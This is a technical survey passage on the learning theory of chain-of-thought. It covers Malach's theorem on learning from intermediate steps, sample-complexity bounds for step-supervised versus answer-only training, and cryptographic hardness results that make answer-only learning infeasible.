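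m(ε/T, δ/T)

examples. With that many texts, the rule for each position has an error of at most ε/T, except with probability δ/T. The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their probabilities. Adding up over T positions therefore gives a total error of at most ε, except with probability δ.

To keep the total error of a 1,000-token chain to 1%, each rule may be wrong on only one text in 100,000. The number of examples needed typically grows like 1/ε, so learning the whole chain takes about 1,000 times as many texts as learning a single position to 1% error. Joshi and colleagues later removed most of this dependence on chain length by reusing one rule at every position.

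During training, each rule predicts its token from the correct earlier tokens, a practice called teacher forcing. When generating text, the predictor uses its own earlier tokens instead. If it would predict every token correctly from the correct earlier tokens, its first generated token is correct, so it also predicts the second from correct tokens, and so on to the end. The final answer is therefore wrong with probability at most ε.

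### The universal learning theorem

The full argument has five steps:

1. Take a Turing machine that computes the target function in T(n) steps, and convert it into a threshold circuit for inputs of length n.
2. Turn the circuit into a linear predictor with one gate per token.
3. Run this predictor on random inputs and save the complete texts.
4. Fit a new linear rule for each position to these texts.
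5. Run the new rules one after another on a new input, and read off the last token.

This gives Malach's main theorem. For every function that a Turing machine computes in T(n) steps, and every distribution of inputs of length n, there is a set of training texts from which a linear predictor can efficiently learn to approximate the function. Each text has a length polynomial in T(n). Malach points out that the theorem would cover even a program with general intelligence, if one exists. By contrast, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn all such functions from inputs and answers alone.

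The theorem depends little on linearity. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, derive an equivalent result from the fact that every efficiently computable function is a combination of polynomially many small functions, each depending on only a few variables. They show that the whole function is learnable if there are training sets for each of the small functions. *On efficiently computable functions, deep networks and sparse compositionality* (2025) gives a similar result in which the number of examples and the training time are polynomial in the size of the circuit that computes the function.

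### The forerunner from 2022

The idea of learning a complicated function from its intermediate steps goes back to a 1988 paper by Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan, according to Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, first proved that this works for neural networks trained on text-like sequences.

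One theorem concerns a simple recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and updates a vector of numbers after each, using the same weights at every step. If each intermediate token in a task depends on a constant number of earlier tokens, gradient descent reaches any desired accuracy with a polynomially large network and polynomially many updates. The bound grows exponentially with that number, so each step must depend on only a few tokens. Every function in P has a polynomial-size circuit whose gates each take few inputs, so the theorem covers all of P.

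The main example is the parity of an unknown half of the input bits. The chain gives the parity of each pair of relevant bits, then of each group of four, and so on up to the whole set. For 256 input bits, 128 of them relevant, this takes 64 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 127 tokens. Without the intermediate parities, ordinary gradient descent on the full data needs exponentially many updates.

Wies and colleagues also trained transformers the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model from 2018, on inputs of 8 to 256 bits. At 32 bits, a model trained without the intermediate parities had learned nothing after more than two million training steps, while one trained with them learned the task easily.

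Malach's theorem uses an even simpler predictor and has a much shorter proof, but it gives up the shared weights. It also led to the question of how many intermediate tokens are necessary, which Wies and colleagues had left open.

### Length complexity

Malach defines the length complexity of a class of functions, for a given class of predictors, as the smallest T such that, for every function in the class, some predictor computes it in T steps. A more powerful predictor may need fewer steps to compute the same function.

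For linear predictors, the length complexity of parity on n bits is at most proportional to log n, even if only an unknown subset of the bits counts. Malach relies on a small threshold circuit that Kautz described in 1961. One way to build such a circuit is to write the number of ones in binary, starting with the highest digit. For seven bits with s ones, the predictor writes

t₁ = [s ≥ 4]

t₂ = [s − 4t₁ ≥ 2]

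t₃ = [s − 4t₁ − 2t₂ ≥ 1]

If s = 5, the chain is 1, 0, 1, which is 5 in binary. The last digit is 1 exactly when s is odd, so it is the parity. The XOR predictor is the same construction for two bits. The predictor ignores a bit by giving it zero weight in every sum.

This takes 9 tokens for 256 bits and 20 for a million. The chain can be much shorter than for Amiri and colleagues' hard-attention transformers because the linear predictor's weighted sum includes every bit at once.

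Malach also studied predictors in which each step computes the parity of at most k earlier tokens. Their length complexity is proportional to n/k. This many steps are enough because the bits can be arranged in a tree in which each step combines k tokens into one. With fewer than n/k steps, some input bits would never be read, because each step reads at most k tokens.

Larger steps shorten the chain but are harder to learn. The learner must find out which tokens each step combines, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with k. Statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through averages and include variants of gradient descent, take time roughly proportional to that number. The table gives examples for n = 1,024.

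| Tokens combined per step (k) | Length of the chain | Possible rules for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,023 | About 525,000 |
| 4 | 341 | About 4.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 32 | 33 | About 5 × 10⁶⁰ |

Other algorithms, such as Gaussian elimination, can find a parity rule quickly if the data contain no errors. Shorter chains are also not always harder to learn. A linear predictor needs only 11 tokens for 1,024 bits, fewer than any predictor in the table, and its rules are easy to learn. Malach suggests looking for a property of function classes that would determine their length complexity, just as existing measures determine sample complexity.

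### Stories and multiplication

Malach tested simple predictors on two tasks. The first used TinyStories, a collection of artificial short stories written in simple words. The linear model turned each of up to 64 tokens into a vector of 256 numbers, applied one linear layer to all of them, and converted the result into scores for the next token. It had about 162 million parameters and trained for five and a half hours on one A100 GPU.

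The model and two small transformers continued 50 story openings, and GPT-4 graded each continuation from 1 to 10. A separate program, LanguageTool, measured how many continuations had no grammatical errors.

| Model | Parameters | Grammar | Creativity | Consistency | Plot | No grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 33 million | 8.0 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 62% |
| Transformer | 1 million | 6.9 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 59% |
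| Linear | 162 million | 6.3 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 64% |

The linear model often wrote grammatical sentences, but its stories rambled. In one, Alice lies down for a nap and starts to cry. GPT-4 gave the linear model lower grades than it gave a transformer with less than 1% as many parameters. The experiment shows that a linear model can produce passable simple text but doesn't test the theorem directly, because the stories contain no chains of intermediate computation.

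The second task, multiplying two four-digit numbers, is a closer test. Malach used a network with 775 million parameters, two nonlinear layers and no attention. The training texts split each number into digits, listed the 16 products of a digit from the first number and a digit from the second, and then gave the final sum. A special token stood for each pair of digits to be multiplied, so the network could learn these products as a table. Extra zeros gave all texts the same length. The network trained on 75% of all pairs of four-digit numbers for 17 hours on one A100 GPU.

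| Model | Exact answers | Correct digits |
|---|---|---|
| Network without attention, 775 million parameters | 96.9% | 99.5% |
| Goat, a transformer with 7 billion parameters | 96.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-4 | 5.3% | 61.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.2% | 61.9% |

Malach took the figures for GPT-4 and Goat from a 2023 paper by Liu and Low, who had trained Goat for arithmetic. The comparison with GPT-4 mostly shows the value of training on worked examples in a convenient format, since GPT-4 was a general model without that training. A transformer with 70 million parameters, trained on examples in Malach's format, got only 72% of digits right. Malach suggests that a larger transformer might do better but would need far more computation.

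### Where the training text comes from

Malach's theorem assumes that the training texts come from a predictor that already computes the target function. Someone must therefore have an algorithm for the function and run it on many inputs before training begins. The learner copies this algorithm and doesn't have to discover it. Ordinary text rarely meets the theorem's assumption, because authors skip steps, use different methods and make mistakes.

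Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, studied what happens when most training texts skip the intermediate steps. A fraction p of the texts show the running parity after each bit, and the rest give only the final parity. They proved that, with greedy decoding, a linear predictor trained on this mixture does no better than guessing if p is below 1/3 and predicts the parity perfectly if p is above 1/3.

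The threshold comes from the choice between continuing and stopping. The first token of a full chain is the first input bit. A short answer matches that bit half the time by chance, so the first token equals the first bit with probability p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2. Among these texts, the share that continue is

p ÷ (1 + p)/2 = 2p/(1 + p)

which is more than half only if p > 1/3. Below that, the predictor writes the first bit and stops. At p = 0.25, for example, only 40% of these texts continue.

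Transformers showed about the same threshold in experiments with 25 bits. With 50 bits and p = 0.25, their accuracy was still at chance after training on millions of texts. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 100% within a few updates. In the simplest version, the model generates answers and trains again on the correct ones. Full chains are always correct, while short guesses are correct only half the time, so each round doubles the odds of a full chain. Even if only 1% of the original texts show the steps, six rounds are enough to pass the threshold.

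Multiplication gave similar results. Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers to multiply two five-digit numbers, with the steps shown in a quarter of the training texts. Accuracy under greedy decoding stayed near zero until reinforcement learning raised it to about 100%. With seven-digit numbers and steps in only a tenth of the texts, the models never learned the full chains of steps, so reinforcement learning had no correct chains to reinforce.

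Learning can also be hard when different predictors write the chains, even if every chain is correct. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* considers two linear predictors that always reach the same correct answer by different steps. Each writes the chains for some of the inputs, and the learner knows which predictor wrote each chain. The learner can copy each predictor, but a copy may fail on inputs for which its original wrote no chains in training. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn the target function from such data in general. If the learner may submit two answers, it can give one from each copy, and at least one is likely to be right. Learning is also efficient if someone filters out a modest number of chains that all come from one predictor.

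Finally, the class may contain no predictor that fits the text exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures the distance between the distribution of a predictor's texts and that of real texts. If the best predictor in the class is at distance ε², next-token training can produce one whose distance grows like ε²H for texts of H tokens, up to some maximum. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm for linear predictors that output probabilities can keep this growth factor constant as H grows. The problem does not arise when some predictor in the class fits the text exactly, as in Malach's theorem.

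### Separate weights for every position

Malach's predictor has separate weights for each position, unlike any real language model. For 100 input bits and a chain of 10,000 tokens, it needs about 51 million weights. It also can't produce token 10,001, because it has no rule for that position. Joshi and colleagues call this the theory's "major deficiency". Their own attempt to simulate circuits with a single linear rule needed up to about sᴸ · n steps for a circuit with s gates, depth L and n inputs. For 1,000 gates and depth 10, that bound is more than 10³⁰ steps.

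Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026), in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, reduced this to about s² steps at any depth. Their predictor is a single threshold rule that weights each token by how far back it is, with one weight for the latest token, another for the token before it, and so on. If the chain listed the gates one after another, the weight for the latest token would have to serve for the connection from gate 1 to gate 2, the one from gate 2 to gate 3, and those between all other consecutive gates.

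The solution is to leave gaps between the steps where gates write their outputs, and the rule writes 0 in those gaps. If four gates write their outputs at steps 1, 2, 5 and 7, the distances between them are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, each occurring once, so every connection gets its own weight. Sets of numbers whose pairwise distances are all different are called Sidon sets, and a 1941 construction by Paul Erdős and Pál Turán provides one for s gates with numbers no larger than about s². A fixed procedure spaces out the input bits in a similar way before the computation starts.

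The single rule can still be learned efficiently from full chains by linear programming, so the universal theorem holds without separate weights. However, the chain must be longer. For 1,000 gates, it takes about a million tokens instead of a thousand, up to a constant factor. Magen and colleagues also prove that any simulation of s gates that writes out each gate's value and gives each connection its own weight in this way must take about s² steps in the worst case.

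They tried the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They trained an ordinary image network, which classified 72.15% of the test images correctly. A single neuron, trained on records of that network's internal values for 4,000 images, reached 72.11% and agreed with the network on 99.5% of test images. The neuron used a different activation from the threshold rule, and at the ten output steps it passed its sums through unchanged. As in Malach's theorem, the hard part was done before the neuron's training began. Here, the network had already learned to recognize the images, and the neuron learned to copy it.

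### A fixed input length

Both Malach's theorem and the single-neuron version fix the input length n in advance. Each length needs its own weights and training texts, so neither result guarantees that a predictor trained to multiply four-digit numbers can multiply five-digit ones.

A linear rule with d weights also depends only on the last d tokens. Joshi and colleagues point out that it therefore can't do a computation that needs more than d bits of memory, however long the chain. Their Turing machine predictor avoids this limit by using attention. Learning such a predictor only requires reading the rows of the machine's transition table off the chains, and the same table works for inputs of every length.

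## How many worked examples does such learning need?

The number of examples needed depends mainly on how many predictors the learner must choose among. Malach's bound on the number of examples grows with the chain length T. Joshi and colleagues reuse one rule at every step, which removes most of this growth. Several papers in 2026 showed that with step-supervised training, the number of examples need not grow with T at all.

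### One rule for every step

Suppose the class F of possible predictors is finite. A time-invariant predictor uses the same member of F at all T steps, so there are at most |F| different functions from inputs to answers, however large T is. If each step could use a different member, there would be up to |F|ᵀ.

This count leads directly to a number of examples. Call a predictor bad if its final answer is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. The probability that a bad predictor answers m random examples correctly is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most |F| bad predictors, so the probability that any of them passes all m examples is below |F|e^(−εm). This falls to δ once m reaches (ln|F| + ln(1/δ))/ε. With that many examples, the learner can safely choose any predictor that fits them all. Joshi and colleagues state the bound with an extra factor of 2:

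m ≤ (2/ε)(ln|F| + ln(1/δ))

The argument uses only the final answers, so the bound also holds for training on answers alone. If each step used a different predictor, ln|F| would become T ln|F|.

In principle the bound also covers real networks, because a computer stores each weight in a finite number of bits. A billion 16-bit weights allow 2^(16 billion) networks. For 1% error and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 2.2 trillion examples. This is an upper limit, and far fewer may be enough.

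### VC dimension and Littlestone dimension

Many classes are infinite or so large that ln|F| is useless, so theorists measure them in other ways. A class shatters a set of inputs if every possible labeling of those inputs with 0s and 1s is produced by some member of the class. The VC dimension, introduced by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. On such a set, the labels of some inputs don't constrain the labels of the others.

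For example, there are infinitely many rules of the form "output 1 if x is at least θ", but their VC dimension is 1. No such rule outputs 1 for a number and 0 for a larger one, so the class cannot shatter two numbers. Threshold rules with d weights and a constant have VC dimension d + 1.

The Littlestone dimension, from a 1988 paper by Nick Littlestone, is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner in a guessing game. The opponent presents inputs one at a time, and the learner guesses each label before the opponent reveals it. Some member of the class must fit all the revealed labels.

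With the rules for x and θ, the opponent can always ask about the middle of the range where θ might still lie and declare the learner's guess wrong. Each mistake halves the range. If θ has 2²⁰ possible values, about a million, the opponent can force 20 mistakes. If θ can be any real number, there is no limit to the number of mistakes, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite although the VC dimension is 1. For any set of rules, the VC dimension is never larger than the Littlestone dimension.

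### What the steps save

Joshi and colleagues proved the following bounds for predictors that write 0s and 1s. Each entry omits a factor of 1/ε and terms logarithmic in 1/ε and 1/δ.

| Property of the class | Steps shown | Only answers shown |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many members | log of the number of members | log of the number of members |
| VC dimension D | D log T | D · T |
| Littlestone dimension L | L log T | L log T |

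The entry D log T comes from counting the patterns of labels a class can produce. To reproduce m training chains of T tokens each, a predictor must choose the right next token at mT places. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension D can produce at most (eN/D)ᴰ patterns of labels on N inputs, if N is at least D. With N = mT, the logarithm of this bound is D log(emT/D), which replaces ln|F| in the earlier argument.

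For D = 10 and 1,000 chains of 1,000 tokens each, the million binary tokens could form 2^1,000,000 patterns, but this class can produce fewer than 2^181 of them. Doubling the chain length multiplies that limit by only 2^10.

If the data contain only answers, they omit the tokens the predictor wrote in between. Each input has up to 2ᵀ − 1 possible continuations of fewer than T tokens, so the answers to m inputs may depend on how the predictor behaves on about m · 2ᵀ texts. By Sauer's lemma, the logarithm of the number of possible answer patterns is then at most about D · T. Joshi and colleagues prove that some classes do need a number of answers proportional to D · T. For every D and T, they give a class of VC dimension D and a distribution of inputs for which fewer than DT/2 answers are too few for any learner. For some target in the class, the learner's error is at least 25% with probability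 at least 80%.

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) gives a simple example of a class of predictors with VC dimension 1. Each predictor has its own infinite sequence of bits, which the learner doesn't know. If the text so far matches the beginning of the sequence, the predictor writes the next bit of the sequence. Otherwise it writes 0.

Now consider sequences that begin with T zeros, and use as inputs the strings 0, 00, 000 and so on, up to T zeros. After T steps, the answer to an input of k zeros is bit k + T of the sequence. The answer to each input is therefore a different unknown bit, and knowing one doesn't help predict another. But the full chain for k zeros contains bits k + 1 to k + T, which include the answers to all the shorter inputs.

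Suppose T = 1,000 and each example uses one of the 1,000 inputs at random. About 460 full chains are enough for 1% error with 99% probability, because one of them will very likely start from one of the ten longest inputs. A learner that sees only answers needs about 3,900 examples to have seen 98% of the inputs, and it can guess the rest. For T = 10,000, 460 full chains are still enough, but the answer-only learner needs about 39,000 examples.

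To prove the Littlestone bound, Joshi and colleagues arrange the possible continuations of all m inputs in one tree of depth m(T + 1). Each predictor follows a single path through the tree. A version of Sauer's lemma for trees limits the number of different paths to a polynomial in mT, whose logarithm is proportional to L log(mT/L).

### Short programs that run for a long time

Malach's theorem requires more examples the longer a computation runs. Joshi and colleagues argue that far fewer might be enough, because many slow computations have short programs. For instance, a program that tests whether a number is prime by trying every possible divisor takes only a few lines, but it may need a billion divisions for an 18-digit number.

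There are fewer than 2^(S+1) programs of at most S bits, so ln|F| is at most about 0.7S, and the number of examples needed is proportional to S, however long the programs run. But no algorithm can do this learning in general, because some programs never stop and finding a short program that fits the data is uncomputable. Joshi and colleagues therefore consider programs of at most S bits that run for at most T steps. They look for a class of predictors in which the number of examples needed depends on S and only the training time grows with T.

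The universal class contains one predictor for each Turing machine with S states. These predictors all read the tape in the same way and differ only in their transition tables, so the learner only has to find the table's 3S entries. Each entry specifies one of S next states, one of two symbols to write and one of three moves. That gives 6S possibilities per entry, so the class has (6S)³ˢ members.

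For a machine with 100 states, 1% error and a 1% chance of failure, the finite-class bound gives

m ≤ (2/0.01) × (300 × ln 600 + ln 100) = 200 × (1,919.1 + 4.6) ≈ 385,000.

About 385,000 examples are enough whether the machine runs for a thousand steps or a billion. If each step had its own table, the same formula would give about 384 million examples for a thousand steps and 3.8 × 10¹⁴ for a billion.

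| States | Possible tables | Examples for 1% error and 1% chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 10⁵³ | 25,500 |
| 100 | About 10⁸³³ | 385,000 |
| 1,000 | About 10¹¹³³⁴ | 5.2 million |

Training on longer runs still takes more computation, because the learner has to process the whole chain. At a billion steps each, 385,000 chains contain 3.85 × 10¹⁴ tokens.

### Filling in the table

With the steps shown, finding a predictor that fits the data is simple. The learner starts with an empty table. At each token of a training chain, it works out the state and symbol from the text so far and copies the token into the matching row. If two tokens require different entries in the same row, no predictor in the class fits the data. Otherwise, the learner can fill any rows still empty at the end however it likes.

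The table for adding 1 to a binary number has six rows, and the chain for the input 111 fills three of them:

| State | Symbol read | Entry copied from the chain |
|---|---|---|
| carry | 1 | (carry, 0, −1) |
| carry | blank | (done, 1, 0) |
| done | 1 | (done, 1, 0) |

The input 110 adds the row for "carry" and 0. The machine never uses the other two rows, because in the state "done" it always reads the 1 it has just written. Two well-chosen chains are therefore enough for the learner to learn to add 1 to a number of any length.

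This learner needs fewer than 385,000 chains. The learned table can err only on inputs that use a row missing from the training chains. If more than a fraction ε of inputs use at least one row from a given set, the probability that m training chains all miss that set is below e^(−εm). A table with 300 rows has 2³⁰⁰ sets of rows, and summing the bound over them shows that (300 ln 2 + ln 100)/0.01, or about 21,300 chains, are enough for an error rate of at most 1% with 99% probability. The 385,000 figure also covers training on answers alone, where there may be no efficient way to find the table.

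### Does the length of the chain matter at all?

Joshi and colleagues left open whether the log T factor in the step-supervised bound is necessary. The factor is small, about 30 for a billion steps, so the question is mainly theoretical.

For linear predictors, Hanneke and colleagues show that it is unnecessary. Their learner treats every token of every chain as a separate example and chooses the rule that separates the 0s from the 1s by the widest margin. At most d + 1 of these examples determine a rule with d weights, and leaving out any of the others doesn't change it. Suppose we set aside one of m + 1 chains at random and train on the other m. The learned rule is the same as the one learned from all m + 1 chains, which gets every token right, unless the chain set aside contains one of the d + 1 decisive examples. The expected error is therefore at most (d + 1)/(m + 1) at any chain length.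 For 100 weights, about 10,100 chains are enough to keep it to at most 1%.

For general classes of binary predictors with finite VC dimension D, Hanneke and colleagues prove a bound of (c/ε)(log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) examples, where c depends on the class but not on T. Up to logarithmic factors, c is D times the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension of the class when inputs and predictors swap roles. The dual dimension can be as large as 2^(D+1), so for D = 10, removing the log T factor may multiply the bound by about 2,000.

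*A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) gives another bound that doesn't depend on T. It is proportional to (L + log(1/δ))/ε, where L is the Littlestone dimension. In the game against an opponent, the first wrong token of a chain is also a mistake in predicting a single token, so the opponent can't force more than L wrong chains. This argument works for any alphabet, but the bound is infinite when L is infinite.

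Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, settled the question. The number of examples needed is at most proportional to

(DS dimension + log(1/δ))/ε

for every chain length and every rule for when to stop. The Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension extends the VC dimension to larger alphabets, and for binary tokens the two are equal. The guarantee covers every token of the chain as well as the answer. No bound in terms of the DS dimension can be better by more than a constant factor, because a chain of one token is an ordinary classification problem. Learning to write a billion tokens correctly therefore needs about as many examples as learning to write one.

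The proof couldn't use the DS dimension directly, because running a predictor in a loop can increase it. Li found a class whose DS dimension rises from 2 to at least 3, and introduced a related measure, the parity dimension, which looping never increases.

### A vote at every token

Li's learner is impractical because, for each new input, it builds a graph of all the chains that the class could produce on the training inputs and the new one. The obvious alternative is to choose any predictor that reproduces the training chains, but Li proved that this can require more examples than necessary. A learner that picks one of the fitting predictors at random may need on the order of D log T/ε examples.

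*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) achieves the optimal rate for binary tokens using bagging, a method Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. The learner draws several random samples from the training chains, with repetition allowed, and finds a predictor that fits each sample. These predictors then generate text together, choosing each token by majority vote. The number of examples needed is proportional to (D + log(1/δ))/ε.

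If five predictors are each wrong at a different one of 1,000 steps, each would write a faulty chain alone, but they can write a perfect one by voting on every token. At least four of the five are right at every step, and all five continue from the token that won the vote. To keep the chance of failure at 1%, the method needs 18 predictors for chains of a thousand tokens and 38 for chains of a billion.

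Voting multiplies the computation needed for each token by the number of predictors. Altabaa and colleagues avoid this by using the group to generate chains for fresh inputs, then training a single predictor on those chains. If the group was trained on n chains of T tokens each, about n log(nT) fresh inputs are enough to keep the same rate. For 10,000 chains of 1,000 tokens, that is about 161,000 inputs.

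| Result for step-supervised training | Number of examples, up to constants and the terms in ε and δ | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | D log T | Any predictor that fits |
| Hanneke and colleagues | D × dual VC dimension, with further logarithmic factors | A vote that a few chains determine |
| Doron-Arad and colleagues | Littlestone dimension | A learner built for the game |
| Li | D | A graph for each new input |
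| Altabaa and colleagues | D | A vote among predictors trained on random samples |

These results describe how the number of examples grows. The constant in Altabaa and colleagues' proof is more than 87,000, so the formula isn't useful for planning a training run. Their method also needs a procedure for finding a predictor that fits the examples. Linear programming works for linear rules, and filling in the machine's table works for Turing machines, but no procedure is known to be efficient in general for large neural networks.

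### Every rate between constant and linear

In answer-only training, the number of examples needed depends on T for some classes. Hanneke and colleagues show that almost any rate of growth in T is possible. Let r(T) be any whole-number rate that never decreases and satisfies r(T₁ + T₂) ≤ r(T₁) + r(T₂). Then there is a class whose answers after T steps have a VC dimension between r(T) and 2r(T), and the number of examples needed grows at the same rate.

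The construction restricts where the hidden bit sequences may contain a 1. For a rate of √T, the allowed positions are 1, 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on, each a square plus one, and the whole pattern may be shifted. The VC dimension equals the largest number of allowed positions in any stretch of length T, which is 10 for T = 100 and 100 for T = 10,000.

Because so many rates occur, Hanneke and colleagues also prove that no dimension characterizes growth slower than T. Such a dimension would be finite for exactly the classes with slower growth, and its value would determine a bound that also grows more slowly than T.

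If the Littlestone dimension is finite, the number of examples that answer-only training needs grows at most logarithmically in T, and Doron-Arad and colleagues prove that this bound can't be improved in general. For every d, there is a class whose Littlestone dimension L is at most proportional to d and whose answers have a VC dimension of at least order L log T. Training on the steps therefore removes a factor of log T that is sometimes unavoidable in the number of examples for answer-only training.

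Linear predictors are an exception, because their data requirement stops growing with T. There are only about 2^(d²) threshold rules on d bits, up to a constant in the exponent, so on the order of d² answers are always enough. Joshi and colleagues did not know whether this many were ever necessary. In *On the VC Dimension of Autoregressive Linear Threshold Functions*, Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) proved that the VC dimension is at least d²/3024² for T ≥ d². At fixed accuracy, answer-only training therefore needs on the order of d² examples, compared with on the order of d for step-supervised training.

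The proof stores a table of labels in the weights. Each row of the table becomes the binary digits of one weight, such as 21 for 10101. The input selects a row and a digit, and the predictor recovers the digits by repeated comparison. Since 21 ≥ 16, the first digit is 1. The remainder 5 is less than 8, so the second is 0, and so on. A single comparison gives little information about a weight, but a long chain can recover all of its digits. The constant in the lower bound is tiny, so the bound exceeds d only for more than nine million weights.

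The advantage of seeing the steps also depends on the examples being drawn at random. In the game against an opponent, linear predictors make on the order of d² mistakes in the worst case, whether or not they see the steps.

### Random tokens, imperfect classes and longer inputs

All the bounds so far assume that the correct predictor is deterministic and belongs to the class. Language models choose tokens at random, so a training chain is one sample of what the predictor could have produced. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, study learners that must estimate the probability of the final token. They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

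At equal accuracy, learning from chains can then be arbitrarily harder than learning single tokens. But if n examples are enough to learn single-token probabilities to accuracy ε/T, then n chains are enough to learn the final probability to accuracy ε. The deterministic results largely carry over to linear predictors that output probabilities. With d weights and T = d², d/ε chains or d²/ε answers are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

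There is no general theory of step-supervised training for the case where no predictor in the class fits the data, perhaps because the chains contain errors. Joshi and colleagues call this a major challenge. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the errors of next-token training can then grow with the length of the text. Altabaa and colleagues handle one mild case, in which a single predictor is trained on chains chosen by the group's vote, though no single predictor may match that vote. If the group's error is ε̂, the trained predictor's error is at most 5ε̂ plus a term that shrinks as the number of fresh inputs grows.

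The theory also assumes that each problem has only one correct answer, whereas a theorem can have many valid proofs. It also requires a class in which single tokens are learnable. Hanneke and colleagues construct a class of infinite VC dimension where learning the answer requires no training data for even T but is impossible for odd T, even when the examples show the steps.

Finally, the guarantees apply to new inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs, with chains of the same length. A time-invariant predictor can run for longer, and the table for adding 1 works at every length. But a machine with 100 states could count the digits of its input and switch to a different procedure after the fiftieth. Training on shorter inputs would give no examples of that procedure, so the learner would fill in its rows of the table arbitrarily.

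## What can be learned from answers without the steps?

On the order of d² answers contain enough information to learn a linear predictor with d weights, however long its chain is. But the learner must also find weights that reproduce those answers, which can take an infeasible amount of computation. Joshi and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time method can learn all such predictors from answers alone if shallow threshold circuits are hard to learn. Those circuits are hard to learn if several well-known cryptosystems are secure.

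### Why hidden steps make the search hard

If the training data include the chain, each token gives one linear inequality that the weights must satisfy. For 100 weights and chains of 1,000 tokens, 10,100 chains suffice for 1% error. They give about ten million inequalities in 101 unknowns (the weights and a constant), and linear programming solves such systems in polynomial time.

If the data contain only answers, the inequality for the last token involves the hidden tokens before it, which depend on the unknown weights. A learner could guess the 999 hidden tokens and solve the linear program, but there are 2^999 possible guesses for each example. It could also try every threshold rule, but for 100 weights there are on the order of 2^10,000 rules.

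The theorem also rules out cleverer methods. It assumes that for some constant depth L and some polynomial size, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every threshold circuit of that depth and size, even to a constant error rate below 50%. Suppose a method could learn linear predictors from answers alone. It could then learn such a circuit C as follows:

1. Collect examples of the circuit, each with an input x and the output C(x).
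2. Use a fixed, fast procedure to rewrite each x as a longer string φ(x).
3. Some linear predictor that starts from φ(x) reaches C(x) after T steps, so the pairs φ(x), C(x) are valid answer-only examples. Run the method on them.
4. To predict C on a new input, rewrite the input and apply the learned predictor.

The string φ(x) can be up to about 10¹⁴ bits long for a circuit with 1,000 gates, depth 4 and 100 inputs. Its length is still polynomial because L is constant, which is all the proof requires. The result holds for learned predictors of any form, so fitting a larger network to the same answers doesn't avoid it.

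The same gap appears when an opponent chooses the examples one at a time. Under the same assumption, Doron-Arad and colleagues show that no efficient learner that sees only answers can keep its number of mistakes polynomial. With the steps, an efficient learner can make at most on the order of d² log d mistakes.

Learning from answers alone can be hard even when the hidden chains are short. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* gives a linear predictor that simulates a two-layer threshold circuit with s gates in 2s − 1 steps. Under an assumption about lattices, answer-only learning is hard when the allowed chain length grows slightly faster than log d · log log d. Under an assumption about pseudorandom generators, it is hard when the allowed length grows with d at all. Whether answer-only learning is hard for some fixed chain length remains open.

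If the predictor chooses its tokens at random, the answers may also contain very little information about it. Doron-Arad and colleagues construct two predictors that a learner can quickly tell apart by seeing single tokens. A learner that sees only the answers after T steps makes on the order of 2ᵀ avoidable mistakes over about 4ᵀ rounds. For T = 15, 2ᵀ is about 33,000 and 4ᵀ is about a billion.

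### Which cryptographic assumptions imply the hardness

With a public-key cryptosystem, anyone can produce training examples by choosing a bit, encrypting it and pairing the encrypted message with the bit. A learner that predicts the bit for new encrypted messages can decrypt without the secret key. If a shallow threshold circuit can decrypt messages with the secret key built in, learning such circuits is at least as hard as breaking the cryptosystem.

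Joshi and colleagues list several problems whose hardness would imply their assumption.

| Problem assumed to be hard | Threshold circuits that are then hard to learn |
|---|---|
| Inverting RSA encryption, recognizing squares modulo a composite number, or factoring certain products of two primes | Some constant depth |
| The decisional Diffie–Hellman problem, which underlies many key-exchange systems | Depth 4 |
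| Finding the shortest vector in a lattice where it is much shorter than the others | Depth 2 |
| Proving that random logical formulas have no solution | Depth 2 |
| Predicting the output of certain very simple pseudorandom generators | Depth 2 |

Any one of these assumptions is enough for the theorem, so it would still have a basis if one cryptosystem were broken. A large quantum computer could factor numbers and solve Diffie–Hellman problems, so those two assumptions apply only to learners on ordinary computers. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* relies on lattice problems, which researchers believe are hard for quantum computers too.

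In November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum attack on lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, explains that the attack exploits the algebraic structure of module lattices. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for their security. The attack does not affect the learning theorems, because they use unstructured lattices.

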